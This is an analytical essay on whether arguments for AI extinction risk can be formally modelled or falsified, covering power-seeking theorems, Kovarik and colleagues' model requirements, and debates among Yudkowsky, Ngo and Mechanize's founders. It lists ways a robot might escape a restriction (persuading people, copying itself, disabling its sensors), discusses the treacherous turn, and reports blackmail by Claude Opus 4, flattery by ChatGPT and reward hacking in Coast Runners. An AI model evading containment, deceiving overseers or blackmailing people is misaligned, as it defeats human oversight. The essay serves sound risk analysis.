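The theorems gave critics much of what they had hoped for from formal rigor. Bostrom had written that certain means are useful for "a wide range of final goals", and readers could accept this without asking how anyone measures the range. Turner's proof had to specify a measure, and it counted every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Once this was explicit, others could see that training might heavily favor some rearrangements, and that redrawing the off state as Dreamland would change the result. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to specify how low a neglected value can fall for their proof, which nobody had needed to do before.

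The defenders' worry about invented assumptions also came true. To prove anything, the researchers had to assume that agents find the best plan, that the world has finitely many states, and that machines can trade their values against each other without limit. Turner and Tadepalli removed some of these assumptions but kept the vote count. The title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is accurate, but readers who don't know that "tend" refers to a count could badly misread it as a forecast about trained AI systems. They would be less likely to make that mistake with an essay, because an essay doesn't look like a proof.

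Still, the mistakes were easier to correct than they would have been in prose. Thorstad could build Dreamland because the theorem's conditions specified exactly what he needed to build, and Turner could name the assumption about reward that he had come to reject. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much training will lead AI systems to care about people, and whether it will lead them to accept correction. Researchers can investigate that by experiment, which they could not do with the claim that a wide range of goals leads to power-seeking.

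## Could any manageable model test the claim that misaligned AI would cause extinction?

The theorems about power-seeking and neglected values each cover one step toward catastrophe, in worlds far simpler than ours. Testing the whole claim that a misaligned AI would kill everyone would take a richer model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) identify some features it would need. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but they suspect that any model rich enough to test it would be too complicated to solve. If so, the danger could be real and still be "invisible to current scientific methods".

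### A rocket aimed at the Moon

They explain their method with an imaginary dispute, which borrows its subject from Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue but makes a different point. Alice has built a rocket that can't steer and has pointed it straight at the Moon. Bob expects it to miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They agree to settle this with a model. VojtaKovarik and Mattsson (2024), in *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?*, tell the story at greater length and stress that Alice and Bob are testing Bob's argument, which is easier than predicting what the rocket will do. They don't need to model, for example, the chance that the rocket explodes soon after launch.

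Their model can get a lot wrong and still be good enough, even if it is a flat drawing with no gravity in which the Moon moves in a straight line. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, has a radius of about 1,740 km and moves at about 1 km per second. A rocket aimed at its center therefore has about 29 minutes to reach it before it moves out of the way. The rocket would have to average 220 km per second, roughly twenty times the speed needed to escape the Earth, so Bob is right, and a more accurate drawing would not change that.

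The drawing does have to include what Bob's argument is about: a direction for the rocket, a Moon that moves, and a way to compare the two travel times. If the Moon stands still, every well-aimed rocket hits it. But a drawing with all of these features can still be useless. If the Moon is a point with no width, even the fastest rocket misses. So checking a model for necessary features can rule it out but can't establish that it's a good one.

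### The claim and its premises

Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to a claim they call the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law. It holds that virtually any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. The claim is weak because it requires extinction only under unlimited optimization, which may be impossible for any real machine.

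Their argument for the law has four premises. People will specify their values imperfectly, because ideas such as "happy" and "alive" are many layers of abstraction away from physics. An imperfect goal gives the machine a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for materials or energy. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because human bodies depend on those surroundings. Restrictions will not contain a sufficiently powerful machine, because there are so many ways around them.

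For this last premise they imagine a robot whose builders have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could talk a person into acting for it, or upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer. It could damage its own cameras so it no longer sees the line. Or it could use a trick its builders never thought of.

### What the model has to contain

Each premise leads to a requirement for the model. Human concepts can't be basic parts of it. If the agent chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm", the modeler has assumed away the difficulty of defining harm. The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually anything, which rules out Gather Town, an online world for virtual conferences where the objects are static. Some outcome must represent human extinction, so even a perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe would not qualify.

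The agent also needs at least one way around restrictions. Other agents might respond flexibly to what it does, it might be able to copy itself, the restrictions might be physical parts of the world it acts on, or the world might work in ways that its designer doesn't know about.

Whatever the argument, whoever built or chose the model must have been aiming for at least rough accuracy. The rules of chess accurately model a game in a park but poorly model a war between medieval kingdoms. A modeler who treats them as a model of war, in order to draw conclusions about deaths, can't defend those conclusions by pointing out that the rules accurately model the game.

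For a rigorous result, the model must also be solvable. Kovarik and colleagues call a model solvable if outstanding experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal. Simple Markov decision processes are solvable. So is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which computer scientists solved in 2015 after running thousands of processors for more than two months.

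The requirements make a model harder to solve. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid can be in 100 states, one for each square. If it can also destroy any square, each square is either intact or gone, and the number of states rises to $100 \times 2^{100}$, or about $10^{32}$. If the restrictions are part of the world, then so are the robot's memory and its record of its goal. The modeler then needs a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, which AIXI does not provide.

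Two of the requirements are also in tension. To prove that an agent causes extinction, the modeler needs an exact definition of extinction, but the argument assumes that people can't define such things exactly. One way around this is for one person to build the model's world, knowing exactly who in it is alive, and for another person who knows less to write the agent's goal. A crude test may also be enough. If the agent has removed the atmosphere, the modeler can tell that everyone is dead without an exact definition of "alive".

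Kovarik had run into the problem while trying to model proposals for aligning AI. In the models he could analyze, a new proposal worked, but so did reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI on people's ratings. Those models were too simple to contain the problem that the proposal was supposed to solve, and he couldn't analyze the richer ones he imagined. He did find some manageable models in which only the new proposal worked, but only by giving up any claim to realism.

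### Two games and an economy

Coast Runners is a boat-racing video game, well known in AI safety because an AI trained to score points in it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Its designers had not foreseen this, so to a limited degree the game meets the requirement about getting around restrictions. But the scenery is fixed, and the worst that can happen is a boat crash, which could represent the captain's death but not human extinction.

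Minecraft does better, because players can break down nearly every block for materials. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a model of the Earth built inside it, which would meet the first three requirements but give the agent none of the four ways around restrictions. Resources also matter less in Minecraft than in reality. A character whose only goal is to sit still for as long as possible needs very little, whereas a real machine with that goal would need power and spare parts.

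An economist's model can have the opposite strengths. *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, a response to Cowen, begins with a textbook economy in which consumers own goods and trade them at market prices. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it can kill all the others and take what they own ($k = 1$) or leave them alone ($k = 0$). If $e_{ij}$ is the amount of good $j$ that consumer $i$ starts with and $p_j$ is its price, the AI can spend

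$$(1-k)\sum_j p_j\,e_{1j} \;+\; k\sum_i\sum_j p_j\,e_{ij}.$$

An AI that starts with 1 percent of the wealth can spend a hundred times as much, at the same prices, if it kills everyone. There is always an equilibrium in which it kills everyone, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

The result is correct, but killing is an option written into the model, and nothing in the model's economy can be taken apart. The post's author admits that adding the option feels "almost like cheating" and that the model doesn't show whether an AI could kill everyone. A commenter wanted the model to include production because people can make things as well as own them, so an AI might do better by keeping them alive. The model rules out this possibility by assumption.

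| Requirement | Coast Runners | Earth in Minecraft | Kill-or-trade economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts are not basic parts | partly | yes | no |
| Almost anything can be dismantled | no | yes | no |
| Extinction is a possible outcome | no | yes | yes |
| The agent can get around restrictions | slightly | no | no |
| Experts can solve it | doubtful | no | yes |

The economic model is still useful for identifying disagreements. Its author wanted skeptics to say which part they reject, and someone who replies that AI will never be able to kill everyone has at least done that. Cowen wanted more. A contributor to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* sent him a preliminary model in which AI systems become better aligned for a while, then much worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. By the contributor's account,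 Cowen agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Another commenter there thought any mathematical model at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", the phrase Friedrich Hayek used in his 1974 Nobel lecture to criticize economists who imitated physics.

### How strong the impossibility is

Kovarik and colleagues observe that each requirement seems to add complexity, and conclude that rigorous evaluation might be exceedingly difficult, but they do not prove that a suitable model must be too complicated to solve. A model's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas with $10^{23}$ molecules because they don't need to follow each one, and the Bit Universe lets an agent burn nearly everything in it but is still simple enough to analyze. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in a few lines, but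 no general procedure can predict whether a given pattern will ever die out. Perhaps a good model of extinction requires mathematics that nobody has invented yet, as Alice and Bob's problem would if they lived before calculus.

Solvability is also a stricter standard than Cowen's, since nobody proves theorems about the best strategy in the climate models he cited as examples. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model that fails only on solvability could still be useful for experiments. But while a climate scientist can simulate a hotter planet without heating a real one, testing what an extremely capable agent would do in a simulated world requires building such an agent, which adds to the risk if the risk is real.

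Weaker agents are safer to experiment on, but we may learn less from them. Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* makes a deliberately extreme comparison to aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. The aliens want to know whether the humans will conquer them, but they have only mice to experiment on. The author thinks small AI models are considerably more informative than the mice would be, though less so than most machine learning researchers assume.

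The requirements also come from one argument, and VojtaKovarik and Mattsson warn that they depend heavily on how that argument is phrased. Changing the argument may allow a simpler model. Kovarik and colleagues expect similar requirements to apply to other arguments for extinction, but they don't work through any. The full list matters mainly for confirming the whole argument. Because the argument needs all four premises, a critic can defeat it by refuting one, using a model that covers only that premise. For example, if someone showed that a badly specified goal usually gives an agent no reason to disrupt its surroundings, the argument would fail, though its conclusion might still be true for another reason.

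Even a model that established the weak law would not show how capable a machine must be before a typical goal becomes fatal. The law could be true whether that threshold is slightly above human ability or beyond what physics allows. To tell these cases apart, a modeler would need a measure of how hard a machine is optimizing. In the post announcing *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik describes his unpublished work on this problem as "pseudo-math" because it relies on vague concepts, such as optimization power, that he doesn't yet know how to define formally.

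The paper's best option is to break the question into parts and model each separately, as the power-seeking and value-fragility theorems had already begun to do. One participant in the discussion of Cowen's challenge offered $300 for a model of another part, the returns on self-improvement that Yudkowsky had asked both sides to plot. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, can repeatedly compile improved versions of itself without causing runaway improvement. In the factory-building game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A good model should explain this difference. It should also fit the historical record, which rules out any model implying that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. Separate models don't show how the parts interact, for example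 whether a system's ability to resist correction grows faster than people's ability to notice its mistakes.

### Whether extinction is the right outcome to model

Readers of the announcement mostly questioned its focus on literal extinction. One commenter called that an odd outcome to study, because it depends on matters such as whether aliens would pay an AI for human minds. Kovarik replied that the method works about equally well for other outcomes. Another commenter used the paper's own method to argue against studying extinction. An AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them alive if it expected to meet another AI that would pay for them, so a model without such incentives can't test a claim about extinction, just as a model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's claim. The commenter suggested defining the outcome as people losing all power over their fate. This change is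 sensible, and it removes a requirement from the list, which shows how much the difficulty depends on the choice of claim.

The research institute RAND tried to test the extinction claim without a solvable model. One of its researchers wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would refute it. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, answered that an AI that had taken control could order some people to kill others and would have billions of years to finish. If that is the argument, testing how many people a given weapon could kill leaves out the most important question, which is whether people could permanently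 lose control.

### Chimpanzees and ground sloths

A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to Cowen by imagining someone asking, ten million years ago, for a mathematical model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. (The apes alive then were ancestors of both chimpanzees and people.) The two animals lived on different continents, and a ground sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight. There was no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone worried about the sloths would have had to make up stories in which apes invented weapons. Those stories would have been right, since human pressure probably did wipe out the large ground sloths, according to a research summary in Popular Archaeology.

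The example shows that a threat can be real even when nobody can model it, but it is convincing partly because we know what happened. Ten million years ago, a storyteller could have invented equally convincing but false stories about elephants, dolphins or parrots.

Nor would a modeler have been entirely helpless. Let $N$ be the number of sloths, $K$ the number the land can support, $r$ the fastest rate at which they can multiply, and $h$ the share that a new predator kills each year. A standard equation for a hunted population is

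$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - hN.$$

The population settles at $K(1-h/r)$ if $h$ is less than $r$, and otherwise dies out. If sloths can increase by at most 5 percent a year, a predator that kills 4 percent a year leaves a fifth of the original population, and one that kills 6 percent eventually wipes them out. Ecologists now use more detailed population models and past climate data to study how the giant sloth *Megatherium* disappeared. Ten million years ago, a modeler could have worked out that any predator that killed more than a few percent of a slow-breeding species each year would endanger it, but could not have known the kill rate $h$, because it depended on spears that nobody had made yet.

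## Does refusing to formalize make the case unfalsifiable?

Critics worry that an argument nobody will make precise can survive any evidence, because its proponents can decide afterward what it meant. Even if nobody can yet write a good model of extinction, the classical arguments might still imply something about existing AI systems. A critic who accepts that a formal model isn't yet possible can ask for those implications instead.

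A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation people could make in time would count against it. The time limit matters because people could test the claim that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone by building one and waiting, but if the claim were true, nobody would be left to record the result.

### Informal, untested and untestable

An informal theory can make a risky prediction. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost a foot long, and predicted that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. He based this on a prose argument about how flowers and insects adapt to each other, with no equations. Entomologists described the moth in 1903. A fully formal theory can still be hard to test, as macroeconomists have found.

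Some theories have clear consequences that nobody can check yet. If the Earth goes around the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus and first detected it in 1838. The shift is less than one arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) for every star but the Sun, and the best instruments of 1600 could measure nothing smaller than about sixty. Copernicus was right, but for most of that time nobody could carry out this test. His followers had other evidence in the meantime, such as Galileo's observation in 1610 that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's Earth-centered system ruled out.

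A theory that permits every outcome is untestable in a worse way than one we lack the instruments to test, because better instruments would not help. "The next AI model will resist its operators or it won't" is an obvious example. "AI is more dangerous than it looks" is a less obvious one, if the speaker never explains how AI would look if it were safe.

### Ngo asks for a prediction

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky spent hours arguing online about why advanced AI would be dangerous, and Ngo asked whether expected utility theory had made any successful predictions. The theory describes an agent that gives each possible outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$, meaning how much it wants that outcome, and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

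$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o).$$

Yudkowsky expects very capable AI systems to choose in roughly this way. Much of his case depends on it, because an agent that plans for the outcomes it wants has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

To show why he trusts the theory, he suggested the exercise of finding a way to drain money from an agent whose choices break the theory's rules. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for each swap to a drink she prefers. If she starts with coffee, she pays for tea, then for juice, then for coffee again, and ends up with the drink she began with and three dollars less. Such preferences can be expensive, but the exercise does not show that capable agents lack them, because an agent may never meet anyone who offers those trades.

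Ngo wanted a different kind of evidence, a case where someone had used the theory to make a prediction that turned out to be right. Yudkowsky said this seldom happens, because people have already made shallow predictions that cover the deep ones. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. His imaginary skeptic answers that everybody already knew that, so it doesn't count. Yudkowsky thought the skeptic had failed to imagine how the world could have been different. If evolution had not shaped what animals want, they might have wanted to roll down hills instead.

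He thought expected utility theory was in the same position. It predicts that people want some things more than others, find some possibilities more likely than others, and act to get what they want most through the likeliest route. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the person will look for another. He said there are only two major examples of general problem-solving minds or processes to learn from, natural selection and humans, and everyone has already seen what both of them did. People can reason carefully about what each theory implies for those two cases, or they can claim to be too humble for that while relying on some other theory they haven't stated.

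Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence. But people have often greatly overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits the data they already have, and he thought falsifiable predictions were nearly the only reliable protection against this. He was more worried because there were only two examples, and a theory of intelligent agency had apparently predicted nothing new about either. He expected a deep theory to be useful in surprising places, as probability theory was in producing the central limit theorem, which explains why the averages of many independent quantities form a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, including the rules for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought that would be too easy, and he was right, because a programmer who writes expected utility into an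 algorithm learns nothing about whether it would appear by itself in a trained neural network.

In their exchange, Yudkowsky said his theory implies the same kind of claims about things nobody can verify yet as about things anyone can verify now. Ngo said that could be true of any theory. Yudkowsky replied that it is true only if someone derives the predictions incorrectly, and Ngo answered that whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly was "the very point at hand". Nearly everyone accepts that people want things and plan to get them, and the dispute is about the steps from there to an AI that resists correction. A formal derivation of those steps would have helped, because a reader who can't follow them in prose has to trust someone who can.

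### The exact theory and the rough one

Expected utility theory does forbid some behavior when people state it exactly. Suppose someone prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, then

$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000).$$

The same person should therefore prefer a 25 percent chance of 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of 4,000. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported asking people in Israel to make both choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, 80 percent took the certain 3,000. In the second, 65 percent took the 20 percent chance of 4,000. Because these majorities must overlap, some people made both choices, which no set of utilities allows.

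Expected utility theory, in its exact form, fails to describe at least some human choices. Yudkowsky meant something looser. The one advance prediction he offered Ngo was that if developers train a large neural network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the paths that lead to them, and multiply those weights to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. He said it would do this "by default, usually, roughly". With that hedge, Kahneman and Tversky's findings don't refute the theory, but someone then has to work out how rough the behavior can be before an AI stops being dangerous in the way Yudkowsky expects.

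Ngo did not accept this as a successful prediction from Yudkowsky's theory, because nobody could check it in 2021. But it was testable in principle, and researchers who have highly capable networks can look for the behavior.

Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than physics allows. If the question were about thermodynamics, he said, he would tell people that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and the debate would be over. He compared himself instead to someone lost in a forest who works out which way is north and starts walking, with less confidence than a person who has a map. He also pointed out that the best political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions without a clearly stated theory. That example helps Ngo more than Yudkowsky, because we know those forecasters are well calibrated from scoring hundreds of probabilities they wrote down in advance.

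Earlier that day, Ngo had asked how likely it was that a "miracle", meaning a development that Yudkowsky's model did not anticipate, would save people from advanced AI. Yudkowsky preferred not to give a number but said it was less than 10 percent, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one. That is a confident estimate to make without a formal model.

### What Popper and Lakatos would ask for

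In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudoscience, Karl Popper (1957) described telling the psychologist Alfred Adler, in Vienna in 1919, about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain anything. It could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child both feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

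Albert Einstein had taken a risk that Adler had not. His theory of gravity implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what physicists could derive from Newton's theory. If photographs of the 1919 eclipse had shown no shift in the stars' positions, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out some outcomes, and that evidence supports it only if the evidence could have contradicted it.

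Part of the 2021 exchange resembles the conversation with Adler. Ngo mentioned the human instinct not to kill, which people don't usually experience as a way to reach some goal. Yudkowsky answered that the instinct still fits people's goal-directed structure, and that people have poor insight into that structure. He may be right, since evolution could have produced the instinct because of its consequences. But if calculating the consequences of an act and refusing to calculate them both fit the theory, an observer needs to know what behavior would contradict it. Kahneman and Tversky found behavior that contradicts the exact version, but the rough version still needs an example of what would count against it.

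Popper thought an untestable theory could still be true. He believed Freud and Adler had seen much that was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology. He also held that testability comes in degrees. He would ask Yudkowsky which observations would make him give up his view. If there were none, Popper would say the view was not science, which is a milder criticism than saying that AI is not dangerous.

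Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's in London, thought scientists are often right to keep a theory that seems to have failed a test. Astronomers kept Newton's laws for decades after learning that Mercury's orbit did not fit them. Newton's laws imply nothing about the night sky until someone adds auxiliary hypotheses, such as a list of the planets and their masses, so an unexpected orbit might mean only that the list is incomplete. Lakatos called the part of a theory that scientists protect the "hard core". He wrote in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970) that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory".

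This protection is conditional. Each time scientists repair a theory, the new version should predict something that its rivals make improbable, and some of those predictions should come true. If the repairs only explain away failures, the series of theories is degenerating. Lakatos let facts that people already knew count as successful predictions, which helps Yudkowsky, because both of his examples of general problem solvers were already known. Einstein's theory gained a lot of support from getting Mercury's orbit right, although astronomers had measured the discrepancy with Newton's theory long before. But the fact must be one that rival theories have difficulty explaining. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a research program earns no credit for predicting common knowledge. Practically every theory of human behavior, including those that AI optimists hold, implies that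 people want some things more than others.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed a repair of the kind Lakatos had in mind. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that AI could become vastly more capable by improving itself, but ordinary training with huge amounts of computing power produced powerful systems first. He said his old arguments were still true of self-improving AI, but other things were also true and happened sooner. In Lakatos's terms, he kept the hard core and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that no other route would get there first. Ngo replied that an unstated premise like this turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky accepted that people should learn to state such premises. If he had written this one as a numbered premise in 2008, he and Ngo would not have had to argue thirteen years later about whether its failure counted against him.

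### The charge from Mechanize

The most direct version of the critics' reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues ask for a theory with some support from the systems people can study, not for an existing unfriendly superintelligence. If the theory implies nothing about those systems, they write, "then it is functionally unfalsifiable". In the book's main chapter on AIs' preferences, they count about 800 words of dialogue between imaginary aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no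 experiments.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to anticipate language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and of then insisting that their theory had always been compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues can't tell whether the two men reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to be proved wrong, but think the result is the same and call the method closer to theology than to science.

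Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone in situations the training data never covered. Millions of people use AI systems in such situations every day, they say, and rarely if ever catch one doing this. If they are right, the theory does predict something about existing systems, and the evidence counts against it. That contradicts their first complaint, that the theory can't be tested.

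Popper's examples suggest a way to reconcile the two complaints. He thought Freud's theory had never been testable, but that Marx's early predictions were testable and false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted the theory until nothing could refute it. Barnett and his colleagues have a better case if they mean that Yudkowsky and Soares resemble Marx's followers. Anyone can check that charge against the record of what the two said and when.

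Some of the trouble comes from the vagueness of the word "alien". The book's online supplement lists six kinds of bad behavior by real AI systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update, and antisemitic outbursts by Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what one would expect from systems with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail, flatter and hate one another too, so the list fits human drives better. S.K., who replied to the essay on an online forum, points to the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and two Claude models have shown, which hardly anyone shares. Neither side said beforehand which behavior would count as alien, so each can find examples that suit it. They could settle this without mathematics by agreeing on a list of behaviors before the next model comes out.

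### Cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same argument could be made about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or planning to poison everyone, and the cookies are consistent with both.

Both sides are right about the cookies. If a generous coworker and a poisoner are equally likely to bring cookies, then the cookies don't change the odds. We still eat them because people have had many coworkers and almost none were poisoners. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligent AI, so the main disagreement is over what to believe before seeing one act nicely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most of the goals that could make an AI act nicely would have terrible results if it pursued them hard,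 but their argument has the weakness Turner found in counting arguments. Barnett and his colleagues rely on experience with chatbots, which have not yet been in a position to take over.

A suspicious person could also send a cookie to a laboratory. Similarly, researchers can examine the inside of an AI's network, or test how the system behaves when it believes it could do harm and get away with it. Each of these tests could support the suspicion or count against it. Someone who says friendly conversation proves nothing ought to be able to suggest a test that would.

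### Which rival is the test against?

Defenders of the classical arguments have replied that a prediction can be testable against one rival and not another. Suppose a dog is sitting in a burning room. One observer expects the fire to grow and kill the dog, a second expects the fire to go out, and a third expects it to grow without hurting the dog. When the room gets hotter, the second observer is wrong, but the other two both expected the heat. On this view, people who warned about AI made risky predictions compared with those who thought human-level AI was centuries away or would remain a passive tool, but not compared with optimists who also expected capable agents soon. If both groups predicted the same early evidence, it supports neither over the other.

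Lakatos would agree with much of this, since he saw falsification as a relation between competing theories. But the reply goes too far if it means that falsifiability is purely relative. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" each rule something out, while "the sky is green or not green" rules out nothing, whatever theories it competes with. The reply also doesn't justify high confidence. If two theories have predicted the same things so far, the evidence so far is no reason to be 95 percent sure of either, and anyone who is that sure must have got the confidence from somewhere else.

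Some defenders add that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is $2^{-60}$, less than one in a quintillion. A beginner who plays chess against a strong program can't predict its moves but can safely predict who will win. These examples give weak support to predictions about unbuilt AI because physicists have measured the half-life on enormous numbers of other atoms, and the chess program has already beaten a great many people. Critics also point out that someone who can predict an end point usually knows something about the path to it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell others where to point a telescope next month.

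### Dangers that give no early sign

Some real dangers do stay hidden. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. A shipyard worker who feels healthy after five years has learned almost nothing about the risk, because he would probably feel healthy whether or not asbestos was dangerous. Doctors discovered the danger by studying people exposed much earlier, but the first workers to handle asbestos had no earlier cases to learn from.

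S.K. similarly argues that no known AI model can survive without people or take over from them, so even a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. Both theories therefore predict that it will behave well. Bostrom's treacherous turn goes further by supposing that the AI behaves well on purpose.

Barnett and colleagues have a good answer. They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Microsoft is already in this position, since it would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. During that stage, an AI with hostile goals would sometimes misjudge its chances and act too soon, as human conspirators do, and people would catch it. A defender of the classical arguments who denies this has to claim that AI will jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful with little in between, or that it will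 be extraordinarily patient and hardly ever make a mistake. Both are substantial claims, and researchers can look for evidence on each as AI systems improve.

The possibility of a hidden danger is also not evidence that one exists. The treacherous turn explains why people might see no warning before a disaster, but they would also see no warning if there were no danger, so the lack of warning is not a reason to believe in the danger.

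### An argument nobody could defeat

In 2013, Yudkowsky identified an unfalsifiable argument on his own side. People in the eleventh century could not have imagined most of what people can do now, and chimpanzees can't understand what humans do, though their brains are fairly similar in design. A mind much smarter than ours would presumably discover possibilities we have never thought of. It would use the ones that help it and ignore the rest, so the things we don't know about should on average make it more powerful than we expect. Yudkowsky wrote that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which makes it "insensitive to reality". He didn't know how people in a world without such possibilities could find out that there were none.

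He said this about only one argument. In a footnote, he predicted that somebody would quote the remark against his whole case for an intelligence explosion, and explained that he had put the argument last because the rest of the case was supposed to stand without it. He also thought the argument added little to what he already believed.

But the admission has wider consequences than he allowed. Whenever someone proposes a way to contain an AI, a defender of the case can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way out that nobody has imagined. The last premise in the argument that Kovarik and his colleagues examined relies partly on such tricks. Sometimes the reply is reasonable, because clever people do escape from places that looked secure. But a defender who gives this reply to every proposal, without saying what sort of containment would work or how strong an AI must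 be to defeat it, is using the argument that Yudkowsky warned about.

We can find evidence for a few limits on what a superhuman mind could do, even without understanding how it would think. Yudkowsky observed that the world is not full of time travelers, which suggests that no intelligence anywhere will ever find a way to travel back to our time. The apparent absence of aliens is similar evidence against faster-than-light travel.

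### How weak tests add up

A theory that makes no dramatic predictions can still lose ground gradually. Yudkowsky gave an example in the same paper. Researchers keep building programs that go beyond all earlier ones in some combination of cleverness and amount of searching, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. He suggested reasoning from this with something like Laplace's rule, by which an event that has not happened in $n$ trials has a probability of $1/(n+2)$ on the next one. After 18 uneventful advances, the chance that the next one sets off an explosion is 5 percent. The chance that at least one of the next $m$ does is

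$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

which is 50 percent for the next 19. After 98 uneventful advances the two figures are 1 percent and 16 percent. Yudkowsky gave no such numbers, but he did conclude that the next advance was unlikely to start an explosion and that some later one was much more likely to. Someone who reasons this way has to become a little less worried each time nothing happens.

The same kind of bookkeeping works for two competing theories. Suppose a risk theory gives a probability of 0.8 to the observation that a new AI system passes some difficult test of its behavior, and an optimistic theory gives it 0.9. Someone who starts with even odds multiplies them by $0.8/0.9$ each time a system passes. One pass changes the probability of the risk theory from 50 percent to 47, which nobody would notice. If ten systems pass and the results are independent, the odds become

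$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.31 \text{ to } 1,$$

or a probability of about 24 percent. Each failure multiplies the odds by $0.2/0.1 = 2$, so it cancels almost six passes:

| Passes out of ten | Odds for the risk theory | Probability of the risk theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 to 1 | 24% |
| 9 | 0.69 to 1 | 41% |
| 8 | 1.56 to 1 | 61% |
| 7 | 3.51 to 1 | 78% |

No single result refutes either theory, and neither needs a formal model of how an AI works. A person who gets 0.8 from a rough informal judgment must still accept what follows from it arithmetically. Someone who starts 99 percent sure of the risk theory would need 39 passes in a row to come down to even odds, which is slow but possible.

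Both sides have to state their probabilities before they see the results. If the risk theorist waits until ten systems have passed and then says the theory gave each pass a 0.9 chance, both theories give the results the same probability, and the results don't change the odds between them. The theorist might sincerely believe this, since it is hard to remember how surprising a result would have been.

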